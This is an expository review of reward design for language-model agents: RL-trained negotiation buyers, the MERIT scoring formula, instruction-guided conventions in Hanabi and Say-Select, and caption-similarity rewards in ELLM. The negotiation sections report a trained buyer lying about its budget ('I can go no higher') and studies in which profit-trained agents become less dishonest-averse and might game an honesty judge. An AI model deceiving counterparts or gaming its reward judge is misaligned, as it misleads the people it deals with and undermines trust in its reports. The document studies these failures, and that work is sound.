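The buyer and the seller both started as Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and only the buyer was trained. The products came from a dataset of Amazon listings, with 802 for training and 128 for testing. In each training iteration, the buyer negotiated eight times over each of 64 products, sending at most six messages per negotiation. Training favoured the buyer's replies from the negotiations that went best.

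Its behaviour went through four phases:

1. Up to iteration 12, it learned to open with much lower offers. Before training, it had opened close to its budget.
2. From iteration 12 to 20, its offers were so low that sellers often refused, and negotiations dragged on.
3. From iteration 20 to 30, it raised its opening offers a little, and deals became more common again.
4. From iteration 30 to 60, it lowered its opening offers once more, but about 90% of feasible negotiations still ended in a deal.

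Liu and colleagues credit the last phase to persuasion, partly because negotiations grew longer. Their breakdown makes this less convincing, because negotiations where a deal was possible peaked in length around iteration 20 and then settled at a shorter length. They stayed longer only where no deal was possible. The buyer may have learned which sequence of prices works on this seller. Testing a buyer that sends the same prices without messages would show how much the words add.

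In one test, the buyer has $56 to spend on a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The untrained model offers $50, says $56 is its maximum, and pays $56, for a reward of 0. The trained model offers $10, and the seller replies that it can't go below $30. The buyer tries $25 and then offers $30, saying "I can go no higher", although its budget is $26 higher. The seller accepts, and the buyer earns a reward of 26/32.76, or 0.79.

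### Frontier models and difficult sellers

Each model negotiated four times over each test product, with the same Qwen model as the seller.

| Buyer | Average reward | Deals reached | Share of surplus in deals | Offers over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, trained | 0.77 | 92% | 84% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 30B, untrained | 0.01 | 73% | 24% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 92% | 44% | 0% |
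| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.34 | 91% | 37% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.32 | 92% | 33% | 0% |

The larger models closed about as many deals as the trained buyer but paid much more. However, the trained buyer's training had included some 30,000 negotiations with this seller, and the larger models had no earlier negotiations with it. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried GPT-5.4 as the seller, along with three hostile versions of the Qwen seller.

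| Seller | Trained buyer's reward | GPT-5.4's reward as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Begging | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Insulting | 0.50 | 0.13 or 0.23 |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | 0.00 or 0.03 |

The paper's main text and appendix report different rewards for GPT-5.4 with the last two sellers, but the trained buyer leads in both. The hostile sellers are a weaker test than their name suggests, because each is the same model used in training with a short paragraph about its manner added to the prompt.

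GPT-5.4 is the more informative opponent, although the figures for it aren't quite consistent. The trained buyer reached a deal in 75% of its negotiations against GPT-5.4 and reportedly took 41% of the surplus in those deals. Its average reward should then be at most 0.31, not 0.41. The 41% may be an average over all negotiations, including the failed ones. Even a reward of 0.31 would be higher than the GPT-5.4 buyer's, which would be 0.17 by the same calculation.

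However, the GPT-5.4 buyer reached a deal 91% of the time, and each failed negotiation loses the entire surplus. The trained buyer got more surplus for itself, but the total surplus was smaller.

Later work applied the method to sellers. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one seller divided a limited number of messages among several buyers. Frontier models tended to focus on the highest current bid, whereas the trained seller learned to look for the buyer with the most to spend. In these experiments, the simulator has access to both sides' limits, which nobody would have in a real negotiation. *Learning to Sell* (2026) avoids needing these limits by comparing the seller's profit with what it would make by selling its whole catalogue at list price. A shop could make this comparison from its own records.

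### What the formula leaves out

Take the buyer with $50 and the seller with a cost of $30 again.

| Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total gain | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $20 | $0 | $20 | 1.00 |
| $35 | $15 | $5 | $20 | 0.75 |
| $40 | $10 | $10 | $20 | 0.50 |
| $50 | $0 | $20 | $20 | 0.00 |
| No deal | $0 | $0 | $0 | 0.00 |

The reward is highest when the seller gains nothing. Once the two agree, every dollar the buyer saves comes from the seller.

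Contracts with several terms leave room for trade-offs that help both sides, as in DealOrNoDeal. Tabacof and Joglekar trained sellers on contracts with seven to ten terms, rewarding them only for their own side's result. For their two larger models, the buyer's loss equalled 88% and 93% of the seller's gain, and the two sides' combined result barely changed. When they tripled the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, the buyer's loss fell to 55% and 48% of the seller's gain, and the combined result rose. The reward was the same in both cases, so the formula alone doesn't determine whether an agent increases the combined result or only takes value from the other side.

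They also warn that "a programmatic reward is still a proxy", because the agent earns it against a fixed set of opponents. One small seller, trained at ten times the original rate, made most of its gain against a buyer from the same model family as its training partners.

A reward computed from the deal did not penalize the buyer for claiming it could "go no higher" than $30. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained agents on profit and found that they struck better deals but became less honest. When the buyer and seller trained together, the outcome favoured the seller, and their combined gain was lower than before training.

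Liu and colleagues' buyer also starts every negotiation afresh, so a seller who feels cheated can't refuse to deal with it next time. *PieArena* (2026) suggests this matters. In completed deals between language models, a side's share of the gains was about 1.9 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in how much more it lied than the other side, and 1.8 points lower for each standard deviation increase in its relative reputation. These are correlations, so they don't show that lying caused the better deals. But many people would give up 2% of one deal to be trusted in the next, and a reward that only counts the first deal gives an agent no reason to make that trade.

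### A formula fitted to buyers' preferences

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) argues that profit is a poor measure even of what the buyer wants. A buyer who wants a particular camera may prefer a small discount on it to a large discount on another model.

The AgoraBench benchmark has nine kinds of market for goods such as cameras, shoes and wine. One is a plain negotiation over a single product. In the other eight, the buyer and seller may deceive each other, and some of these add a monopoly, payment by instalments or a seller with a bad reputation. Four of the eight offer several similar products.

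They score the buyer with MERIT, a weighted sum of three numbers:

MERIT = 1.01 × CS + 0.88 × NP + 1.10 × AR.

- **CS**, consumer surplus, is the buyer's share of the surplus, as in Liu and colleagues' reward.
- **NP**, negotiation power, is how far the price fell from the seller's opening price, as a fraction of the distance from that price to the seller's cost.
- **AR**, acquisition ratio, is how closely the product resembles the one the buyer wanted. A program compares their text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning.

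The weights come from a survey in which 180 people each compared 20 pairs of negotiations from the buyer's point of view. Oh and colleagues chose the weights that best predicted people's choices, using the same preference formula as a chatbot's reward model. MERIT scored 0.80 at predicting the choices, compared with 0.68 for profit alone, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Suppose the seller in the earlier example opens at $60. Buying the wanted item at $35 scores 2.60, and buying it at $50 scores 1.40. The maximum of 3 still requires a price of $30, at which the seller gains nothing. Fitting the formula to human preferences did not make it fairer to the seller, because the survey covered only the buyer's side.

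For a single product with a fixed opening price, MERIT ranks prices exactly as the surplus reward does. It differs mainly in giving credit for the right product and for closing a deal. Paying the full $50 earns 1.40 under MERIT and 0 under the surplus reward, while no deal earns 0 under both. The credit for the right product is not very strict, since the worst match in the catalogue, sparkling wine for someone who wanted a premium wine, still gets 0.56 out of 1.

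Oh and colleagues put the MERIT formula in the buyer's prompt, rather than using it for reinforcement learning, and told the model to estimate the seller's cost. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the seller, this raised the average score of six recent models from 1.58 to 1.75 for single products and from 1.54 to 1.79 when there were several to choose from. The baseline prompt asked the model to reason before acting, so part of the gain may come from telling the buyer how it would be scored. A separate language-model judge also judged the new negotiations better, at least from the buyer's point of view.

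They also trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, to imitate the negotiations that people had preferred. In markets with several products, its score rose from 0.99 to 1.46. Most of the gain came from closing more deals, as the deal rate rose from 65% to 93%. Dividing each score by the deal rate gives about 1.51 per deal before training and 1.57 after.

MERIT does not measure honesty. In the deceptive markets, the buyer's prompt says that the buyer may be "deceptive or cunning", and buyers scored about 0.10 higher on average there than in the plain market. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that tuning agents for such markets could teach them to lie.

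### Which goals need a judge

| Goal | What the reward requires |
|---|---|
| Stay within budget and pay little | The price and the buyer's budget |
| Win a large share of the surplus, or split it equally | The price and both sides' limits |
| Leave no possible gain unused in a contract with several terms | The contract and both sides' values for each term |
| Never repeat a proposal | The record of offers |
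| Keep a partner's trust for next time | Later negotiations with the same partner |
| Be honest, polite or considerate | A person or model that interprets the messages |

A program can therefore reward some kinds of fairness. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) calculates whether the agreed contracts leave any possible gains unrealized and whether they divide the gains reasonably evenly. Claude's contracts came close to the highest possible total in 21.2% of tasks, but were also fair by this measure in only 8.5%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 14.5% and 8.1%.

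As in Chicken, someone still has to choose the definition of fairness. An equal split of the surplus is a standard solution in bargaining theory, but it means that if an item costs the seller $30, a buyer willing to pay $100 should pay $65 and a buyer willing to pay $50 should pay $40. Some people would call that fair, and others would say it overcharges the keener buyer.

Measuring honesty requires both the numbers and a judge. A program can look up that the buyer has $56, but it can't determine whether "I'm really tight on budget" is a lie. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compute the profits from the price and have GPT-5.2, which is given both sides' true limits, rate honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness. Even without training on profit, all five models tested averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when they were given the other side's limit and the other side wasn't given theirs.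 Adding such a rating to the surplus reward would discourage obvious lies, but the agent could learn to game the judge.

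## Using an instruction to choose a convention in a cooperative game

In a cooperative game, both players want the same high score, unlike the buyer and seller of a used camera, who want different prices. The game supplies the score as a reward, but this doesn't determine how to play, because many ways of playing can earn the same score and each works only if both players use it.

### High scores that depend on the partner

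Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. They score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by *self-play*, meaning with a copy of itself, settles on one of the nine. Two agents trained separately in this way match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They would do far better if both pulled the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out, but agents trained by self-play avoid it because it is worth less.

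The same thing happened in Hanabi, a card game in which players see only each other's cards. Self-play agents scored 23.97 out of 25 with copies of themselves and 2.52 with agents from other training runs. In one pairing, an agent hinted a certain colour to make its partner discard the first card, but the partner took the hint to mean it should play its second card.

Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, randomly swaps the colours that each player sees during training, so a private code tied to one colour stops working. This raised the score with unfamiliar agents from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which cards were playable. Twenty members of a board game club, who knew nothing about the agents, averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. But swapping colours only removes codes that treat one colour differently from another.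 It doesn't determine whether colour hints in general mean "play this card" or "keep this card".

People rely heavily on shared conventions about what hints mean. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated how likely each card play in a large set of Hanabi games was to fail if hints meant only what they literally say. Between human partners, 31.4% of plays were expected to fail on this literal reading, but only 5.3% did. When people played with AI partners, the figures were 39.1% and 22.7%. The human pairs came from a website whose community publishes its conventions, so casual players may depend on them less. A gap like this can also arise without any agreed convention, if a partner tends to give hints about playable cards.

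### Five balls and 120 codes

Hu and Sadigh designed a much smaller game, Say-Select, to isolate the problem. Five balls lie in front of Alice and Bob. Some are worth +1 and the rest −1, and only Alice can see which. She says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either picks up a ball or quits. If he picks one up, they both receive its value, and the ball goes back on the table, now worth −1. The game continues until Bob quits.

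Most people would have Bob pick up the ball that Alice names. When no good balls are left, Alice repeats her last number. Bob has just taken that ball's value, so he knows to quit.

Any other way of matching the five numbers with the five balls works equally well, as long as both players use it. There are 120 matchings in all, and still more codes if the meaning of a number can depend on the number before it. If a person used the obvious matching with an agent that had learned one of the 120 at random, the agent would pick up the intended ball only one time in five on average. The score can't make training favour the obvious code, because all the codes earn the same score.

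### From a sentence to a prior policy

Hu and Sadigh's method, *instructRL*, lets a person choose the convention before training by describing it in words. For Bob, the instruction is "I should select the same number as my partner". A program writes Alice's latest number as text and represents Bob's actions as "0" for quitting and "1" to "5" for the balls. The prompt contains the instruction, the number his partner selected and the unfinished sentence "So I should select".

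GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, then scores each of the six possible endings. If s(a) is the score for action a, the prior policy gives that action the probability

p(a) = exp(β·s(a)) / Σ exp(β·s(b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b, and a larger β favours high scores more strongly.

Bob could not play well by following these probabilities alone. The instruction doesn't mention quitting, and the prompt contains only one number, so GPT-J's probabilities can't depend on whether Alice has repeated herself. The learning agent's input includes her last two numbers, and it can learn from the rewards when to quit.

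### A tie between two actions

Hu and Sadigh combine the prior with two standard learning algorithms. Q-learning estimates a value Q(a) for each action, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then plays on. An ordinary agent picks the action with the highest value. Their version, *instructQ*, picks the action with the highest

Q(a) + λ log p(a),

where λ is a weight and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose that two actions are both worth 1, their prior probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and λ is 0.25.

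| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Learned value | 1 | 1 |
| λ log p | −0.056 | −0.402 |
| Total | 0.944 | 0.598 |

Apart from occasional random moves for exploration, the agent always picks the first action. It would switch to the second if that action were worth at least 0.35 more (0.25 × log 4). At this weight, the prior can outweigh a one-point difference in value only if it makes one action more than about 55 times as likely as the other.

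With a partner, the codes don't stay equally good. Once Bob starts to favor one, Alice earns more by using it too, which makes the other codes worth less to Bob. A small influence early in training can therefore determine which code they end up with.

The second algorithm, PPO, adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. *InstructPPO* adds a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the agent's policy π has moved from the prior:

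KL(π‖p) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/p(a)).

This is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Training should maximise

expected reward − λ KL(π‖p).

Hu and Sadigh print this objective with a plus sign, which would reward the agent for ignoring the instruction. Their loss formula also has a plus sign, which is correct there because training minimises the loss.

*Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) shows that, with the penalty, the best policy for a single decision is proportional to p(a)·exp(r(a)/λ), where p(a) is the prior probability of an action, r(a) is its expected reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. When the rewards are equal, this policy matches the prior, so the agent picks the first action 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. If the first action's reward is 1 point higher, its probability rises to 99.5%.

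### Is the prior a reward?

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the KL divergence splits into two sums:

KL(π‖p) = Σ π(a) log π(a) − Σ π(a) log p(a).

The first sum is minus the *entropy* of the policy, H(π), which is highest when the agent spreads its choices evenly. The second is the average of log p over the agent's own choices. Substituting both into the objective gives

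E[r] − λ KL(π‖p) = E[r + λ log p] + λH(π),

where E is the average over the agent's choices. A KL penalty is therefore equivalent to adding λ log p to the reward for each action and paying a bonus for varied choices. As log p is never above zero, the added reward is really a fine, and it is smallest for the actions that the instruction favours.

The agent keeps choosing both actions in a tie because of the bonus. If it always picks the first, it gets a penalty of 0.056 and no bonus. If it picks the first 80% of the time and the second 20%, the average penalty is 0.125, but the bonus is also 0.125, so the net penalty is zero.

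*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) puts such a penalty in the reward to keep a language model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. Hu and Sadigh mention this as a possible variant of instructRL, but instructPPO has the penalty in the loss. There it corrects the probabilities at each decision, but penalties at later decisions do not count against earlier moves. If the penalty were part of the reward, the agent could learn to avoid situations in which it would have to go against the instruction.

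Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comedy of Estimators* that whether the penalty goes in the reward or the loss can matter a great deal when training language models. With one common way of estimating the penalty from samples, training was stable when the estimate was in the reward. When the same estimate was in the loss, its average effect on the direction of training was zero, and some runs became unstable. This failure comes from sampling, and a program can avoid it in a game with few legal moves by computing each decision's penalty exactly. A penalty in the loss would still leave out how each decision affects later penalties.

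InstructQ is even further from using the prior as a reward. After each move, it updates the learned value according to

Q(τ, a) ← r + γQ(τ′, a′),

where τ is what the agent has observed so far, τ′ is what it has observed one step later, and a′ is its next action. The prior helps to choose a′, but the update does not add λ log p to the value.

Suppose the agent's next move is a choice between two actions worth 0 and 1, to which the prior gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With λ at 0.25, instructQ picks the second action, even though the prior favours the first, and passes its full value of 1 back to the previous move, before discounting. Soft Q-learning, the method Schulman and colleagues analyse, passes back only 0.25 × log(0.8 + 0.2e⁴), or 0.62, because it subtracts a penalty for departing from the prior.

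Whether the instruction acts as a reward signal depends on the version of the method. The instructPPO version approximates a KL penalty in the reward, which is equivalent to an added reward plus an entropy bonus. In instructQ, the only reward is the game's score, and the instruction only influences which action the agent picks.

### Two conventions for Hanabi

In Say-Select, instructQ reached the obvious code in all 10 training runs, each with a different random seed. Only Bob had the instruction in these runs, while Alice learned by ordinary Q-learning and adapted to him. The two runs of ordinary Q-learning alone that Hu and Sadigh show also ended in perfect play, but with codes that a person would struggle to guess.

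Experienced Hanabi players often use colour hints for cards that their partner should play and rank hints for cards worth saving, but the reverse works equally well. Hu and Sadigh wrote one instruction for each convention. The colour version tells the agent to play the specific cards whose colour its partner has just named, and allows it to hint a colour after any other move by its partner. The rank version replaces "colour" with "rank".

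The language models of 2023 could not have handled a full description of a Hanabi position, so the prompt describes only the partner's last move. It also contains a question about one possible action, such as whether to play the card at position A. The positions have letters so that the model does not confuse them with ranks. GPT-3.5 answers yes or no, and the action scores 1 if "yes" is more probable and 0 otherwise. The researchers collected all the answers before training, and model fees for the whole project were about $200.

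The resulting push is weak. In instructQ, an action with a "yes" has an advantage of 0.15 points over an action with a "no" at the start of training, while a successfully played card is worth 1 point. The researchers halve this advantage at regular intervals. By the end of training it is below 0.01, and the agent plays almost entirely for the score.

| Hanabi score, two players | With a copy of itself | With agents from other runs |
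|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 23.96 | 23.77 |
| InstructQ, colour | 23.78 | 23.77 |
| InstructQ, rank | 23.92 | 23.78 |
| PPO | 24.25 | 24.25 |
| InstructPPO, colour | 24.25 | 24.23 |
| InstructPPO, rank | 24.10 | 24.08 |

The instructions barely lowered the agents' scores but clearly changed how they played. The ordinary Q-learning agent used both kinds of hint to point out playable cards, while the instructed agents relied mainly on the kind named in their instruction.

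The instructions can't be why the second column looks like a solution to the convention problem, because the ordinary agents did just as well. All the agents started from the same earlier policy, which plays a card only when the available information guarantees that the card is safe and uses colour and rank hints about equally. Fukushima and colleagues found that a policy of this type treats hints almost literally. Its plays failed only 1.6 percentage points less often than expected from the hints' literal content, compared with 26 points for human pairs. Starting from such a policy makes separate training runs reach similar results, and the instruction then moves them all in the same direction.

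Hu and Sadigh also tested how accurate the prior has to be. They wrote a program that applies each convention as a fixed rule, and GPT-3.5's answers matched it on all 3,852 questions. The program could therefore have replaced the language model in these experiments, but the user would have had to write it.

With a shorter instruction that covered only what to do after a colour hint and what to do "otherwise", GPT-3.5 got about 3% of the answers wrong. Most of the errors in the colour version came after a rank hint, when it often said to play a card it should have kept. Agents trained on these answers still played almost perfectly with agents trained on the correct ones, losing only 0.05 or 0.06 points. The researchers could flip up to 10% to 15% of the answers at random without a noticeable drop in the agents' performance. But the score could not correct mistakes that together formed a different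 convention worth just as many points.

The instruction has to be present during training. When the researchers added the prior to an ordinary agent after training, the agent's score with a copy of itself fell steadily as the prior's weight increased. At best, its score rose only from 21.86 to 22.04 with the colour agent and from 21.13 to 21.30 with the rank agent.

### Ten people and one sentence

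Hu and Sadigh then had ten people play three games each, in random order. Each person played one game with the ordinary Q-learning agent, one with either the colour or the rank agent without seeing its instruction, and one with the other instructed agent after reading its instruction.

| Partner | Average score | Games lost | Average when not lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 9.80 | 5 of 10 | 19.6 |
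| InstructQ, instruction hidden | 7.80 | 6 of 10 | 19.5 |
| InstructQ, instruction shown | 18.70 | 1 of 10 | 20.8 |

The last column follows from the other two because lost games score 0. Teams that survived scored about 20 whichever agent they had, so nearly all of the difference in the last column comes from lost games. Knowing the instruction mainly helped people avoid mistakes that lose the game, such as playing a card that the agent had told them to save.

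The sample is small, but the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The two instructed conditions had seven lost games in total. If reading the instruction made no difference, there would be only about a 3% chance that one or none of those losses would fall in the informed condition.

People did better with the instruction-trained agent than with the ordinary agent only when they had seen the instruction themselves. These players agreed that the agent followed its instruction (6.0 out of 7) and that the instruction helped them (6.2). They also found the agents more predictable and trustworthy than players who hadn't seen the instruction did, though both groups played with the same policies.

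The training may still have been necessary, because it made the description true. An agent that mixes its hints is harder to describe in a sentence. But Hu and Sadigh did not test people who had read a description of the ordinary agent, for example that it uses both kinds of hint for playable cards, so it is unclear how much of the gain required a specially trained agent.

The participants read and adapted to a convention that the researchers had chosen, rather than writing the instructions themselves. The method, however, is meant to let a person state a preferred convention and get an agent that follows it. This might work less well if the convention is unusual or takes a page to explain.

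The test games between agents would not have predicted these results. The ordinary agent scored over 21 with both instructed agents, despite their different conventions, but people who had not read the instruction lost six games out of ten.

### Can newer models judge the whole game?

Hu and Sadigh objected that verdict-only rewards require the judge to understand the whole game. This was a serious objection in 2023, because no language model could then play Hanabi at a human level, so its verdict on a complete game would have been of little use.

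Results from later models weaken this objection. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had 17 language models play Hanabi in teams of two to five copies of the same model. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with 18 to 23 for experienced people. Teams kept their points when they lost a game, which inflates these scores relative to Hu and Sadigh's.

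The researchers also had models rate every legal move from −1 to 1. They used the ratings from OpenAI's o3 as the reward for training a 4-billion-parameter model, whose Hanabi score rose by 7.5 points, or 156%, to about 12. A small model can therefore learn a fair amount of Hanabi from another model's ratings, without using the game's score as a reward.

This is still only about half of what agents trained on the score achieve, and o3 rated single moves, which is easier than judging a whole game. The models also still struggled to keep track of the history. Four of the best models scored 2.7 points lower on average when they had to work out and remember what each player knew than when a program gave them these deductions. All four date from 2025, and current models may well do better.

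Even a model that understands the game perfectly would not know which convention its partner uses. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) paired DeepSeek-R1 with programs trained to play like people. In two-player games, it averaged 5.43 points without a description of the human conventions and 9.91 with one. The study with ten people found the same kind of gain, but here the model read the description. DeepSeek-R1 still lost at least half of its games, and the best trained agent scored 21.04. With three players, the description made hardly any difference (14.62 against 14.38).

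Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, illustrate the problem with a game simple enough for any current model to understand. Alice sees a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or off to tell Bob which. They earn 10 points if he guesses correctly and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees them a net 5. With an unknown partner who is equally likely to use "on" for cat or for dog, using the light earns them 0 points on average.

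Gemini 3 Pro nevertheless used "light on" for the cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to naturally mean the dog. Models that write programs to play the game often relied on alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog". In German, the same rule gives the opposite code because *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

More capable models did not reliably do better. The small Qwen3-14B usually removed the wall, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking always switched on the light. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to remove the wall, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 did worse when it was told that its partner was an identical copy. It removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise switched on the light whichever animal it saw.

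Hayler and colleagues then gave both players a written principle to avoid any signal that could just as well mean the opposite. The models consistently removed the wall and earned 5 points. The same principle made the models too cautious in other games, where partners could have worked out a code as they played. If both players had an instruction like Hu and Sadigh's, such as "light on means cat", they would earn the full 10 points.

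## Rewarding a match between a caption and a goal

In Say-Select and Hanabi, the game's score could correct the language model's advice. Du and colleagues' method, ELLM (Exploring with Large Language Models), trains a Crafter agent without the score, so training depends on detecting when the agent has reached a suggested goal. Because the language model writes the goals as free text, nobody can program a test for each one in advance, so ELLM relies on captions instead.

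### From two phrases to a number

After each action, the captioner describes the *transition*, meaning the scene before the action, the action itself and the scene after it. A sentence encoder then turns the caption and each suggested goal into a vector, like the text embeddings in MERIT. Du and colleagues use SentenceBERT, an encoder trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. A program measures how closely two vectors u and v line up by their *cosine similarity*:

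cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors number by number and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. The calculation is the same for real sentence vectors, which have hundreds of numbers.

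If c is the caption, g₁ to g_k are the suggested goals and E is the encoder, the program takes the goal that matches best:

s = max over i of cos(E(c), E(gᵢ)).

The *caption-similarity reward* is s if s is above a threshold T, and 0 otherwise. Because s is the maximum similarity across goals, an action that matches two goals earns only the higher of the two similarities. Without the threshold, the agent would earn a little for almost any action, since two phrases about the same game usually have something in common.

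### Paid for grass after chopping a tree

Suppose the caption is "You chopped a tree" and the threshold is 0.5. The caption's similarity is 0.85 with "chop tree", 0.62 with "chop grass" and 0.15 with "drink water". (These numbers are invented.)

| Suggested goals | Best match | Reward | Has the agent reached a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chop tree, drink water | 0.85 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Chop tree, chop grass | 0.85 | 0.85 | Yes |
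| Chop grass, drink water | 0.62 | 0.62 | No |
| Drink water | 0.15 | 0 | No |

In the third row, the agent gets a *false positive reward*, meaning a reward for something it has not achieved. This reward is nearly three quarters as large as the one for a correct match.

Raising the threshold to 0.65 would prevent this, but it could also cause a *false negative reward*, where the agent gets no reward for something it did achieve. The captioner might describe the same event as "You gathered some wood", which has a similarity of 0.58 to "chop tree", and no single threshold handles both captions correctly.

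One remedy is to compare each goal's similarity with those of the other goals. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) does this with images instead of captions. It divides each similarity by a constant τ, takes the exponential, and divides the result by the total over all possible goals, which gives each goal a probability. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the current goal's probability is above a threshold. With τ at 0.1, the similarities of 0.85, 0.62 and 0.15 become 91%, 9% and less than 0.1%. At a threshold of 50%, chopping a tree no longer earns a reward for "chop grass".

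This works only if "chop tree" is in the comparison even when it isn't the current goal. The 2023 experiments used a fixed list of goals that the researchers knew were achievable. ELLM has no such list, because its language model can suggest anything.

### One payment per episode

Before computing the reward, ELLM removes any goal the agent has already achieved in that episode, in line with Hafner's rule for Crafter's own reward.

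Du and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99. Without the filter, an agent could earn 1 at every step by repeating the same easy action, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. Unlocking all 22 achievements once could never be worth more than 22. When the researchers removed the filter, the agent learned to repeat a few easy goals and stopped exploring widely.

In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) found the same in NetHack, a dungeon game with far longer episodes. They tested a simplified ELLM that divides the similarity by N³, where N is the number of times the caption has occurred in the episode. The second occurrence gets an eighth of the first reward and the third gets a twenty-seventh, so endless repetition adds only about 20% to the first reward. With this penalty, the simplified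 ELLM did nearly as well as the best methods in the comparison. Without it, the success rate was zero on all three tasks.

The filter also limits the effect of a false positive, because the agent can receive each mistaken reward only once per episode. But if the program uses the same comparison to decide which goals to remove, it will remove "chop grass" when the agent chops a tree. The agent then can't earn the reward for actually chopping grass until the next episode.

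### When the caption is the name of the action

In the main Crafter experiments, the captioner looked up the name of the action in the simulator, such as "eat cow". The prompt for the language model lists eight verbs it may use and gives example goals in the same form, such as "Chop tree". The caption and goal were therefore often the same two words, which have a similarity of 1. The standard threshold for these runs was 0.99, so a caption had to be almost identical to a goal to count as a match. Searching for matching words would have given nearly the same results as using the encoder.

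Confusing trees with grass is not a problem at that threshold. But an action has the same name whether or not it works. Du and colleagues counted an action as a success if the agent attempted it in front of the right object. An agent facing a stone could therefore earn the reward for "mine stone" without a pickaxe, even though it would get no stone.

This error was rare. Goals that did not fit the agent's situation, including those for which the agent lacked a necessary tool, made up 1.1% of the rewarded goals. However, about a third of the rewarded goals, such as mining grass, made no sense in the game. The agent did what these goals described, so the comparison worked as intended.

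The captions were different in Housekeep, the paper's other environment, where a simulated robot tidies a house. The simulator reports which piece of furniture or container holds each visible object. If the robot tried to put a vase on a shelf but left it on the floor, the caption would describe a vase on the floor. Captions that describe results can distinguish success from failure, which the name of an action can't.

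In both cases, the captions come from the program that runs the game. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) object in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that using this internal information avoids the errors a captioner would make with only the picture.

### A captioner trained on people's descriptions

Du and colleagues also tested a learned captioner. They trained it on 847 captions written by people and 900 synthetic ones, drawn from three to eight wordings for each type of event. Its input combines the images before and after the action with the changes in the agent's inventory and in the set of visible objects. A small trained network converts this input into a prefix for GPT-2, which writes the caption.

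People worded their captions differently from the simulator, writing sentences such as "You built a sword out of wood" and "You just stared at the sea". Captions like these rarely match a goal such as "make wood sword" at a similarity threshold of 0.99, so the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.5.

A *reward confusion matrix* measures the errors. Each row is an achievement that the agent unlocked, and each column is a goal. Each entry is the probability that the row's achievement triggers the reward for the column's goal. A perfect reward would produce 1s along the diagonal and 0s everywhere else. The probabilities in each row come from 27 to 100 examples.

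On average, the reward missed 11% of genuine achievements. Much of this comes from one goal, "chop grass", which the reward missed every time. People described the result of chopping grass, a sapling, and "You collected a sapling from the ground" is not similar enough to "chop grass" to earn the reward. If the matrix covers no more than Crafter's 22 achievements, the average for the remaining goals is at most 7%.

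False positives were common, especially between achievements that share a word such as "wood", "stone" or "collect". Chopping a tree was very likely to trigger the reward for "chop grass" as well as the one for "chop tree". An agent asked to chop grass gets no reward for doing so but is usually rewarded for chopping a tree, so it would not learn what "chop grass" means however long it trained on this reward.

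The matrix doesn't test a harder part of the problem, which is recognizing whether anything was achieved at all. Its examples come from an expert agent and every row is a real achievement, so it has no row for failed attempts or for walking around. During ELLM's training, the researchers also used the learned captioner only for actions that had succeeded according to the simulator, so the captioner only had to identify which achievement had occurred.

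Without a simulator, it would have to do both. Suppose an untrained agent fails 1,000 times for each genuine achievement, and the captioner describes 1% of the failures as successes. Then ten of every eleven matches would be false, before the once-per-episode filter removed repeats. A captioner with a seemingly negligible error rate could therefore produce mostly wrong rewards early in training.

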